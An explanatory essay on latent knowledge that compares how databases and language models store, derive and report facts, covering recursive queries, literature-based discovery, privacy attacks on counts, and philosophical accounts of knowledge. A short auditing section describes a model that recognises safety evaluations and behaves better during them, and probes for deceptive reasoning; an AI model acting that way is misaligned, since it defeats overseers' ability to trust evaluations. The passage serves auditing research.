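# Latent knowledge in models and databases: what querying a system shows about what it stores and what it knows

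## What it means to store, query and know a fact

Latent knowledge is information that a system's state contains or implies but that its records and ordinary output do not express. Most research on the subject concerns artificial neural networks, but ordinary databases also contain latent knowledge. *SQL*, a set of Duke University lecture slides on the standard language for querying databases, includes a table that describes a cartoon family in six rows, with one column for parents and one for children. Three of the rows list Homer as Bart's parent, Abe as Homer's and Ape as Abe's. No row contains both Ape and Bart, and the word "great-grandparent" does not appear in the table. Yet a query that starts at Bart and steps from child to parent three times returns "Ape". If a clerk had copied each row from a separate birth certificate without ever tracing the family line, the query would return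 a correct answer that nobody had recorded, looked up or thought of.

Saying that the database knew who Bart's great-grandparent was combines four claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

The weakest claim is that a system stores (or encodes) the information, meaning that someone or something could in principle recover it from the system's state. The six rows store who Bart's great-grandparent is in this sense, because together they determine the answer even if no one ever works it out.

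A system can contain information that a given reader cannot extract. A reader is whatever turns a state into an answer: a query engine, a trained classifier, a second model, or a person working by hand. Information is decodable only relative to a stated class of readers, and the choice of class matters even for a table of six rows. According to the Duke University slides, the older SQL2 standard had no recursion, so a query could not build on its own results. A user could ask for Bart's parents, grandparents or great-grandparents, but no single query could return all his ancestors. The later SQL3 standard removed that limit without changing the stored data.

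Neither claim is about what the system does with the information. Suppose the table belongs to a program that mails school reports to parents. For Bart, the program finds Homer and Marge. If "Ape" were replaced with any other name, the same letters would go to the same people. The great-grandparent is in the table and easy to extract, but the program does not use that information. Here, a system uses information if its own later computation depends on it, so that changing the information changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

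Finally, someone might mean that the system can report the fact and can tell that it has the fact. The table falls far short of this. Its query engine returns a name when a user supplies the right query, and an empty result for a child whose records stop at the grandparents. The user can't tell from the empty result whether it reflects a gap in the records or a fact about the family.

These claims do not form a sequence in which each one implies those before it. A system may depend on information in a form that no available reader can decode. A correct report may come from a lucky guess or a hint in the question, even if the system's state held nothing relevant beforehand.

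Everyday speech gives little help in choosing among them. In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader remarked that a book can provide information when someone queries it in the right way, but nobody would say that the book knows anything. The reader added that people do say "the database knows that" without seriously crediting it with human knowledge, and that an AI system is still closer to the book than to a person. Another participant would start using the word "know" once a system can justify its beliefs, reason from them and describe what follows from them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and they settle for the common-sense use of the word.

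### How a database and a language model hold a fact

A relational database stores records in tables. Each row is one record, each column holds one kind of entry, and an entry's meaning depends on its place in the table. If a row has "Abe" under parent and "Homer" under child, Abe is Homer's parent, and swapping the names reverses the relationship. The user writes a query that describes the wanted entries, and the query engine works out how to find them. To interpret the entries, the reader still needs some information that the rows don't contain. For example, *The WITH Clause*, a manual page for the common database program SQLite, includes a family table with columns for a person's name, mother, father, birth and death. A comment beside the table's definition explains that an empty death entry means the person is still alive.

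A language model has no rows. It is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that takes in text and puts out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often many billions of them, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of existing text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really came next, and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made that token more probable. For a token $x_t$ that follows $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, training pushes down the quantity

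$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The quantity is close to zero when the network gave the real token a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. If the training text often mentions that Homer is Bart's father, parameters that favour "Homer" after "Bart's father is" lower the total. Nobody enters the fact and nobody chooses where it goes. Developers usually train the model further, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing documents. In ordinary use after that, the parameters stay fixed and are the same for every input.

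Activations are different numbers: the ones that the network computes from one particular input while processing it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, the components read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling, each layer computes

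$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step (Attn) carries information between positions in the text, so the vector at "father" can include the information that the sentence is about Bart. The other step, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately, and many researchers think facts are retrieved there. Both steps add to the running total instead of replacing it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

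A model can therefore store a fact in two ways. Its parameters may hold the fact permanently, as with Bart's father, or its activations may hold it for the length of one input, as when a user pastes in a family tree that was not in the training data. In the second case, the parameters contain nothing about that family.

A more troublesome difference is that a language model uses the same parameters to store facts and to do most of the retrieval. A database keeps the table and the query engine separate, so an engineer can inspect either alone. Finding where a model stores a fact is therefore only a start. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) observes that studies linking facts to particular parameters do not explain how a query reaches those facts during an ordinary forward pass, a single run from input to output.

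When a model answers wrongly, the fact may be missing or the retrieval may have failed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) addresses this ambiguity by defining two terms. A model *encodes* a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one context resembling the text from which it probably learned it. It *knows* the fact only if it answers correctly across a range of questions with different wordings and in both directions. A model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but cannot say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club, does not know the fact in this sense, even if it encodes it. These definitions are stipulated, and they are useful because both concern observable behaviour. They leave open what else the model does with the fact.

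### Where a question can enter a model

The most common way to query a model is with a prompt, which is text that enters at the first layer and leads to an answer after the last. Researchers use the term recall when the model answers an ordinary question with a stored fact. But a prompt tests at once whether the fact is stored, whether this wording retrieves it, and whether training has led the model to give some other answer. Friedl and colleagues isolate the last of these by distinguishing honesty from truthfulness. An honest system accurately reports its beliefs, even if they are mistaken.

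They also call a variable "latent" when the party asking about it cannot observe it directly, a sense that is easy to confuse with the one above. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Latency in this sense depends on who is asking, whereas Bart's great-grandparent is latent for any asker because the rows imply the fact without recording it.

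A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations at a chosen layer. Because the probe does not use the model's own answer, it can succeed where a prompt fails. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probing measures whether information is available in a representation but does not test whether the model causally uses it. Activations may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

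To test whether a system uses information it stores, researchers change its activations or parameters and observe the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues describe two tests. If removing a component makes a behaviour disappear, the component was necessary for it. To test sufficiency, researchers take the component's activations from a run whose input contained the relevant information, insert them into a run whose input did not, and check whether the behaviour appears. The school-report program would fail the necessity test for Ape, because deleting Ape's row changes no letter.

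An investigator can also question a verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in words. This allows open-ended questions without training a new classifier for each property. But the verbalizer's own parameters also hold facts and habits of inference, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may in effect reconstruct the text that the first model was reading and infer an answer from that. A good answer may therefore reflect only the input text, not anything further the first model computed from it.

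Developers often initialize a verbalizer as a copy of the model under study. They do this partly because of what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can, with suitable elicitation, access internal variables that cannot be reliably recovered by studying its behaviour from outside. Privileged information is information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. If a model's report about itself does not draw on such information, it deserves about as much weight as a well-informed observer's guess.

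### Measuring stored information

The claim that information is in the state has a standard mathematical form. It begins with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $X$ is a quantity that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one quantity, $Y$, reduces uncertainty about another, $X$:

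$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after someone has seen $Y$.

Take a register in which half the people are alive and half are dead, and let $X$ be which of the two a randomly chosen person is. Let $Y$ be a faint mark beside the name that agrees with the truth nine times in ten, for the living and the dead alike. Before looking at the mark, an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards there remains

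$$H(X \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the mark carries about 0.53 bits about whether the person is alive. A mark that always agreed with the truth would carry the full bit. One that agreed half the time would carry none.

A mark that was always wrong would also carry the full bit, because a reader who knew to invert it would get every case right. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could recover with unlimited ingenuity and computing time. A file scrambled by a reversible procedure therefore keeps all its information, however hard it is to unscramble. This makes mutual information a suitable measure of what is stored, but it can greatly overstate what a given reader can extract.

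The formula also requires something that varies. The fact that Ape is Bart's great-grandparent is settled, so its probability is 1, its entropy is zero, and no state can carry any information about it in this sense. The question has to range over many children or many possible families. Over such a range, a complete parent–child table leaves no uncertainty about anyone's great-grandparents even before a query runs, so running the query adds no bits about the family. The query does put the answer into a form that a person can read, but the formula doesn't measure that. It also doesn't measure whether any later computation depends on the information, and Barez and colleagues caution that such quantities do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

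### Why an auditor needs the distinction

An auditor who checks a model for dangerous behaviour usually begins with its outputs, but also has reason to examine its internal computation. Two models can give identical answers on every test while computing them in different ways. Barez and colleagues add that a model may distinguish inputs that look like a safety evaluation and behave better on those than on others.

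Suppose a probe separates test prompts from everyday ones with high accuracy. The activations contain the information that a prompt is a test, or at least something correlated with it. In the harmless case, people write test prompts in a recognisable style, the activations reflect that style along with everything else about the text, and nothing downstream depends on it. In the other case, the model's refusals depend on that information, and outside the test it would comply with the requests it has just refused. The probe could be equally accurate in both cases. An intervention that made a test register internally as an everyday request, and changed nothing else, would help to distinguish them. If the model still refused, its refusals would probably not depend on that signal. Similarly, a probe may flag deceptive reasoning, but Barez and colleagues hold that targeted interventions are still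 necessary to find out whether this is a false alarm.

When a probe has low accuracy, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it. Similarly, unsuccessful prompts can't establish that a model lacks a capability.

How much it matters that a model stores information it never uses depends on the purpose of the audit. Such information is harmless if the concern is that the model behaves differently when observed. But if the concern is that a malicious user could obtain instructions for a weapon, storing them is already a problem. Even if the model never acts on the instructions or gives them to an ordinary user, someone with a better prompt or access to the parameters could still extract them.

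## How a database yields answers that nobody recorded

Three rows of the cartoon family's table are enough to follow an unrecorded answer from start to finish. Written with the parent before the child, they are parent(Homer, Bart), parent(Abe, Homer) and parent(Ape, Abe). A recursive rule, of the kind that SQL3 allows, covers ancestors at any distance:

$$\text{ancestor}(x,y) \leftarrow \text{parent}(x,y)$$

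$$\text{ancestor}(x,y) \leftarrow \text{parent}(x,z) \wedge \text{ancestor}(z,y)$$

The first line makes every parent an ancestor. The second line makes $x$ an ancestor of $y$ if $x$ is a parent of some $z$ who is an ancestor of $y$. The query engine starts with no ancestor pairs and repeatedly applies both lines to all the facts it has, until a round adds no new pairs.

| Round | New ancestor pairs | Derivation |
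|---|---|---|
| 1 | Homer–Bart, Abe–Homer, Ape–Abe | The upper line copies the three rows |
| 2 | Abe–Bart, Ape–Homer | Abe is a parent of Homer, an ancestor of Bart; Ape is a parent of Abe, an ancestor of Homer |
| 3 | Ape–Bart | Ape is a parent of Abe, whom round 2 made an ancestor of Bart |
| 4 | None | The engine stops |

A request for all of Bart's ancestors now returns Homer, Abe and Ape.

Changing one part at a time shows what each contributes. If someone deletes the row for Abe and Homer, no rule can lead from Abe to Bart, so the table supplies the particular people and their connections. If someone instead deletes the lower line of the rule, the engine returns only the three parent pairs. That line states that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor, a general fact about families that none of the rows contains. A similar rule would be false of many other relationships. A table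 of who trusts whom could have the same shape, but a person who trusts Abe need not trust everyone Abe trusts. The engine adds no facts about families, since a clerk following the same rule by hand would arrive at the same six pairs.

### What follows from the records, and what "no" means

Logicians call everything that follows from a set of statements its deductive closure. For a set $T$ of records and rules,

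$$\mathrm{Cn}(T) = \{\varphi : T \models \varphi\},$$

where $T \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in every situation in which all of $T$ is true. If the only statements allowed are simple ones about parents and ancestors, the closure of the three rows and the rule has nine members: three parent facts and six ancestor facts. A richer language makes it infinite, because "Homer is Bart's parent" also entails "Homer is Bart's parent or it is raining", and so on without end. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, used the term implicit belief for what follows from a system's explicit beliefs in this way.

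Even simple facts soon outnumber the records. A single line of descent through $n$ people takes $n-1$ rows and yields $n(n-1)/2$ ancestor pairs, so 99 rows covering 100 generations yield 4,950 pairs. A database can derive a pair when a user asks for it, or compute and store all the pairs in advance. Both methods give the same answers, but only the second stores "Ape is Bart's ancestor" as a record before anyone asks.

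Deduction never turns true premises into a false conclusion, but it doesn't correct false premises. If each row independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three rows linking Ape to Bart are correct is $0.95^3$, or about 86%.

An engine also has to respond when the answer does not follow from the records. Given only the three rows, is Marge an ancestor of Bart? No derivation reaches her, and an ordinary database answers no. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, formalised the convention behind that answer in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978). Under his closed-world assumption, a simple fact $A$ counts as false whenever the records do not entail it:

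$$\mathrm{CWA}(T) = T \cup \{\neg A : T \not\models A\}.$$

The full table of six rows lists Marge as Bart's parent, and restoring that row changes the answer from "no" to "yes". This could not happen in ordinary deduction, where adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. A "no" therefore means only that the fact cannot be derived from these records.

How people keep the records determines whether it is safe to assume that anything that does not follow from them is false. An airline enters every flight it runs, so a flight missing from its timetable does not exist. A hospital's list of allergies may be incomplete, because a patient may have an allergy that no doctor has discovered. The assumption can even contradict the records. If a database records only that Bart's father is either Homer or Barney, it does not follow that Homer is the father, or that Barney is. The assumption therefore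 makes both claims false, which leaves the database inconsistent. Reiter proved that this cannot happen with a consistent database made up of plain facts and if-then rules like the one for ancestors.

### Two literatures that did not cite each other

Scientific articles also have implications that none of their authors wrote down. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called these "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His best-known case is Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers or toes constrict until little blood gets through. His 1987 paper, *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on changes that dietary fish oil causes in the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. For example, an ingredient of fish oil can lower the blood's viscosity,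 or resistance to flow, and researchers had reported abnormally high viscosity in Raynaud's patients.

Swanson looked for pairs of literatures that are complementary and noninteractive, terms that Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) define in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. Two literatures are complementary if together they yield useful information that neither yields alone. They are noninteractive if neither cites the other and later articles rarely or never cite them together. The missing citations suggest that nobody has considered the two side by side.

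The method uses three topics, labeled A, B and C. In the original case, A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's disease, and B is whatever connects them, such as blood viscosity. Swanson made that connection by reading titles himself. He and the physician Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help with such searches.

The user starts with a problem, C, and chooses a possible partner, A, either from a list that Arrowsmith produces or from a hunch. The user then searches the titles in MEDLINE, a medical database that held about 8 million records at the time, and saves one file of titles about A and another about C. Arrowsmith finds every word that appears in both files and discards those on a list of about 5,000 uninformative words. The remaining words are candidates for B. For each one, the program displays the matching titles from both files together, and the user reads the articles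 to see whether they contain an A–B claim and a B–C claim that fit together.

That last step requires most of the judgement. The same word may mean different things in two titles, or the articles may make no claims that connect. Swanson and Smalheiser write that recognising a meaningful link takes a high level of subject expertise, and that problems of meaning in natural language are a serious obstacle to further automation. By contrast, the engine can answer the ancestry query without understanding families, because the person who designed the table has already fixed what each column means.

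A search can also produce far more links than anyone could check. Swanson and Smalheiser argue that the possible combinations of articles grow much faster than the literature. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), a letter about Swanson's work, Henry Small and Eugene Garfield proposed letting a link pass through several intermediate topics, which raises the number further. With 100 intermediate topics, there are 100 possible chains of the form A–B–C, but 9,900 of the form A–B₁–B₂–C. Small and Garfield thought such diversity might be good, but it also makes it more likely that a plausible chain will arise by chance.

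### Why the link was only a hypothesis

The claim that fish oil helps Raynaud's patients is not in the deductive closure of the two literatures, even if every article in them is correct. The argument for it goes from one link to the next, as the ancestry rule does, but only the ancestry rule guarantees its conclusion, because a parent of an ancestor is always an ancestor. A substance that improves something associated with a disease may do nothing for the disease. High blood viscosity might be a consequence of Raynaud's rather than a cause, the oil's effect on it might be too small to matter, or another effect of the oil might cancel the benefit.

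Two chains can also suggest opposite conclusions, as in another of the pair's cases. Clinical and epidemiological evidence had suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that it could also worsen patients' cognitive problems. No rule for joining links can determine which effect is larger. They say they bring such articles together to draw attention to a possible association, not to prove it.

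Researchers at Albany Medical College soon randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, without telling patients or assessors who was taking which. They timed how long each patient could be exposed to cold before blood flow in a finger stopped. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. Among those who had an attack in the cold at the start, five of 11 on fish oil and one of nine on olive oil did not have one at a later visit.

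The report gives that last comparison a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would arise about one time in twenty if the oils were equally effective. The result was encouraging, but it depended on very few people, and Fisher's exact test, a common choice for such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the same four counts.

Swanson (1989), in a letter, presented the trial as support for his view that unconnected literatures are potential sources of new knowledge. He quoted a conclusion from a preliminary report, which referred to Raynaud's patients in general, without the restriction to the primary form. The trial also tested only the A–C link. Longer times in the cold are evidence that fish oil helps, but not that it helps by lowering viscosity.

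Later evidence has been less favourable. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covers 20 randomised trials, three of them of essential fatty acids, which include the fats in fish oil. It reports no significant differences for the nutritional supplements studied. It describes most of the 20 trials as negative, of poor quality and done before 1990, so the negative finding is not conclusive either.

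Swanson's next case, published in 1988, has been tested in a longer series of trials. He found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One involved spreading depression, a wave of disturbed electrical activity that moves across the brain's surface. Magnesium can inhibit this wave, which may play a part in migraine attacks. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement in patients who took it.

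That same year, two placebo-controlled trials of magnesium for preventing migraine reached conflicting results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients took either 24 millimoles of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the last four weeks, attacks were 41.6% less frequent than before treatment with magnesium and 15.8% less frequent with placebo. *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996) tested 20 millimoles a day and counted patients as responders if the intensity or duration of their attacks fell by at least half. At a planned interim check, 10 of 35 patients on magnesium and 10 of 34 on placebo had responded, and the investigators stopped the trial. This trial also found no benefit in the number of attacks, so the different measures of success do not explain the conflict.

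Later reviews have not fully resolved whether magnesium prevents migraine. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018) found five eligible trials, three of them favourable, and graded magnesium "possibly effective". In *Magnesium and Migraine* (2025), Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues view the evidence as a whole more favourably, but they too call for larger trials with standardised designs. Three of the eight earlier reviews they list found no clear benefit.

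Before Swanson made the link, some researchers knew that fish oil could make blood less viscous, and others knew that Raynaud's patients often had unusually viscous blood. Nobody can establish whether anyone had already put the two together, since a doctor may have had the idea and never published it. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this and limit their claim to the printed record, which can contain things nobody knows, an idea they take from the philosopher Karl Popper. After 1986, Swanson had a hypothesis with reasons behind it. If fish oil does help Raynaud's patients, the literature already contained what was needed to predict that, but neither Swanson nor any evidence in the literature had yet shown that the prediction was correct.

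### Predictions from word statistics

Swanson's method depends on a person to recognise which claims fit together. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues tried to do without that step in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They trained a small neural network on about 3.3 million abstracts to predict, from each word, the words likely to appear near it. The training gives every word an embedding, a list of 200 numbers that act as its coordinates in space. Words that occur in similar contexts get embeddings that point in similar directions, even if the words never occur together.

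The researchers then looked for thermoelectric materials, which can turn a difference in temperature into electricity. They ranked the names of materials by how closely each embedding aligned with that of the word "thermoelectric", using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The value is 1 when two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some materials scored highly although no abstract mentioned them in connection with thermoelectricity. Their names appeared near terms such as "band gap" and "chalcogenide" (a compound of sulphur, selenium or tellurium), which also appear in descriptions of known thermoelectrics. These terms serve as Swanson's B, but nobody selects them and nobody has to state a claim that connects them.

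To test the rankings, the researchers trained new embeddings for each cut-off year from 2001 onwards, using only earlier abstracts. They then took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet described as thermoelectric and searched later abstracts for them. On average, one of these materials was about eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years as a randomly chosen material from the same pool.

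Part of that advantage came from favoring materials with a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. Most useful thermoelectrics have one. When the comparison was limited to random materials with a band gap according to physical calculations, the factor fell from eight to three. The embeddings had evidently captured more than the presence of a band gap, but a chemist could have obtained a good share of the improvement by considering only materials that have one.

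The test also counted a prediction as a success if anyone later studied the material as a thermoelectric, however well it performed. It therefore measured, at least in part, which materials scientists would take an interest in next. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Sourati and Evans added information about who had published on which materials and properties, so that their model could favour links that existing researchers were well placed to find. It predicted later discoveries considerably better than models that used only the content of articles, particularly on topics with little literature. Knowing who works on what gives no information about a crystal's physics, so some of the success of such predictions must come from predicting what researchers will study.

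Tshitoyan and colleagues did have some evidence about the materials themselves. Their ten top-ranked candidates had an average power factor, which helps determine thermoelectric performance, 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. But these values came from computer calculations. They leave out much of what decides whether a material is useful, such as how well it conducts heat and whether anyone can make it, so a high rank is only a reason to test a material in the laboratory.

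### Two harmless counts and a private record

A query can also extract something that the owner of a database has tried to withhold. Suppose a company holds a health survey of its 500 employees. Its server never displays an individual's answers and refuses to count any group of fewer than 20 people. An analyst asks how many employees have a heart condition, and the server returns 63. The analyst then asks for the number among all employees except the head of accounts, and the server returns 62. Both groups are far above the minimum size. Yet

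$$63 - 62 = 1,$$

so the head of accounts has a heart condition. Had both counts been 63, the analyst would have learned that she does not.

In this example, the survey itself records the private fact, and the two published counts together determine it without stating it, just as the family's rows determine Bart's ancestors. The analyst has to subtract one count from the other and know from another source that the company has exactly one head of accounts. If the counts are exact, the conclusion follows by arithmetic, so unlike Swanson's, it needs no further test.

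The company could refuse pairs of questions that differ by one person, but an analyst could hide the same subtraction in a longer series of questions or split the questions with a colleague. Another defence is to make every count slightly inaccurate. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how inaccurate the counts would have to be.

In their setting, each of $n$ people has a secret entry, either 0 or 1. An attacker may ask how many 1s any group contains, and the server may alter each answer by at most $E$. Suppose the attacker collects an answer for every possible group, then searches for a complete table of 0s and 1s whose counts all come within $E$ of those answers. The true table qualifies, so at least one exists. The attacker may find a different table, but it cannot differ much from the true one.

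To see why, let $k$ be the number of people whose true entry is 1 but whose entry in the attacker's table is 0. The true count for this group is $k$, and the count in the attacker's table is 0. Both are within $E$ of the same published answer, so $k$ is at most $2E$. By the same reasoning, at most $2E$ people have a true entry of 0 but a 1 in the attacker's table. The attacker's table is therefore wrong about at most $4E$ people. With 10,000 people and counts that may be off by up to 50, the attacker gets at least 9,800 entries right.

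A database of 10,000 people contains $2^{10{,}000}$ possible groups, too many for anyone to ask about them all. Dinur and Nissim's more practical result applies when errors are small compared with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people. If the database is large enough, asking about roughly $n(\log n)^2$ randomly chosen groups lets linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method, recover all but a vanishing fraction of the entries. Chance variation in a survey of $n$ people already shifts a count by something on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, so errors small enough for a statistician to ignore don't protect the people surveyed unless the owner limits the number of questions.

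During such an attack, the server only counts records and adds errors to the counts. It does not need to be able to work out what its answers reveal together, and its owner may not realise that they reveal anything.

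## When stored information counts as knowledge

Whether a family table, a medical literature or a health survey knows anything depends partly on what "know" means, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that. Four cases illustrate their disagreements: a book that nobody has read, the family database with its ancestor rule and query engine, a lookup table that pairs every possible question with its correct answer, and a language model that answers most questions correctly.

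The complete lookup table could not exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even the small fraction that make sense would be too many to write down. Such tables are still useful as thought experiments because nobody can fault their answers. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981 to argue that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it. Anyone who denies that the table knows things likewise has to point to something other than its answers.

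### Knowledge without a knower

The most permissive account is Popper's (1968) in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, from which Swanson took the idea that print can contain things nobody knows. Popper distinguishes subjective knowledge, a person's state of mind or disposition to behave, from objective knowledge, which consists of problems, theories and arguments themselves. Objective knowledge does not depend on anyone believing it or claiming to know it.

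Popper gives the example of a computer that calculates and prints books of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use, and perhaps nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Each figure still represents a mathematical theorem, and for Popper each contains objective knowledge. In his view, a book can contain knowledge without having a human author or a reader, as long as someone could decipher it, such as visitors from space who find it after humanity has died out.

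He also imagines a catastrophe that destroys all machines and everyone's memory of how to make and use them. If libraries survive, and people can still learn from them, civilisation may recover after much suffering. If the libraries burn too, recovery takes many millennia. The survivors are equally ignorant at first in both cases, so the difference must come from what is in the books. This is a good argument that written content matters regardless of what anyone currently believes, but a weaker one for calling that content knowledge, because one could equally hold that the books store information and that knowledge returns when people read them.

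On this account, the database and the lookup table both contain knowledge. Consequences that nobody has worked out also count. Popper's example is that people invented the natural numbers but then had to discover facts about primes. Likewise, "Ape is Bart's ancestor" would be objective knowledge before anyone ran a query. A language model's parameters would qualify too if someone could decipher them. But Popper's objective knowledge includes false theories, so a model's confident mistakes could count along with its correct answers. Including false theories suits his subject, which was how science grows through criticism, but it makes the account nearly useless for deciding whether a model has a fact right.

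### Belief with the right cause

The philosopher Fred Dretske characterises knowledge as "information-produced belief" in *Knowledge and the flow of information* (Dretske, 1983). As Jaeger (2004) states the condition, a person knows that something, $s$, has a property $F$ if and only if the person believes that $s$ is $F$ and the information that $s$ is $F$ caused or sustains that belief.

"Information" has a strict meaning here. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives his definition, under which a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

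$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows. For the analyst in the health survey, $k$ includes the fact that the company has only one head of accounts.

Dretske requires a probability of 1, so the faint mark beside a name in the register, which gives a probability of only 0.9, never carries the information *that* the person is alive. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, considers this requirement a mistake, though not one that ruins Dretske's general plan. Few real signals exclude every error. But a lower threshold creates a problem. If 0.9 were enough, a clerk could know that each of three independent rows, each 95% reliable, is correct and still not know that all three are, since the probability of that is only 86%.

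An unread book has no beliefs and therefore no knowledge, although it may carry information to a reader. The same is true of a database or a lookup table, unless we call a stored entry a belief. Popper's logarithms raise another problem. The logarithm of 2 could not have been different, so its value has probability 1 whatever the receiver already knows. The second half of the definition is then not met, so no signal can carry this information, and the definition as it stands excludes knowledge of mathematics.

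For a language model, the first question is whether it has beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed criteria that an internal state would have to meet to count as a belief. Suppose a model does believe that Paris is the capital of France. Its training text also contained errors, so a belief produced by training is not certain to be true. Much the same is true of people who learn from encyclopedias, which is a reason to share Suppes's doubts about the threshold rather than to treat models as a special case. The causal requirement is harder to dismiss. If a random process happened to produce the same parameters as training, the two models would give identical answers, but on Dretske's account only the trained one could know anything.

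### What follows and what a system can work out

In the standard logical model of belief, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world that its information leaves open. A logical consequence is true wherever its premises are, so the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem that follows from them. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

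*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) keeps the possible-worlds model for implicit belief, which covers everything that follows from what an agent explicitly believes. For explicit belief, it replaces possible worlds with situations, which can leave a sentence neither true nor false, or can support both its truth and its falsity. An agent can then explicitly believe both $p$ and that $p$ implies $q$ without explicitly believing $q$. In the family database, "Abe is Homer's parent" is explicit, and "Abe is Bart's ancestor" is implicit until someone stores it.

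A person can implicitly believe a conclusion no matter how much work it would take to reach it. For example, many encryption systems publish a number that is the product of two large primes. The number determines its factors, so anyone who knows the number implicitly believes what the factors are. The system is still secure because nobody can find the factors in a reasonable time.

Computation enters the definition of knowledge in Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. They observe that in the standard model it is the designer of a system who ascribes knowledge to its parts, and nobody assumes that the parts compute what they know. In their alternative, an agent knows what its own procedure can compute. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives a simple version, in which a knowledge algorithm $A$ takes a statement $\varphi$ and returns "Yes", "No" or "?":

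$$K\varphi \text{ holds if and only if } A(\varphi) = \text{"Yes"}.$$

Two databases with identical rows can differ in what they know. An engine whose ancestor search stops at grandparents returns "?" for Ape and Bart, while an engine with the recursive rule returns "Yes". An unread book knows nothing because it has no procedure of its own for answering queries.

As *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* acknowledges, the definition alone allows an algorithm that answers "Yes" to everything. A sound algorithm gives only correct definite answers. It may return "Yes" only if $\varphi$ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only if $\varphi$ is false in at least one of them. This "No" means the agent does not know $\varphi$, not that $\varphi$ is false. The three-row database's "no" about Marge and Bart is sound only in this sense.

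On this account, the lookup table knows the answer to every question, because finding an entry is a procedure and the entries are correct. Applying the account to a language model requires specifying the procedure. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, so whether it knows the answer depends on whether the procedure uses one prompt, or many prompts and a rule for combining the answers. Calderon and colleagues make such a choice in their definition of knowing a fact.

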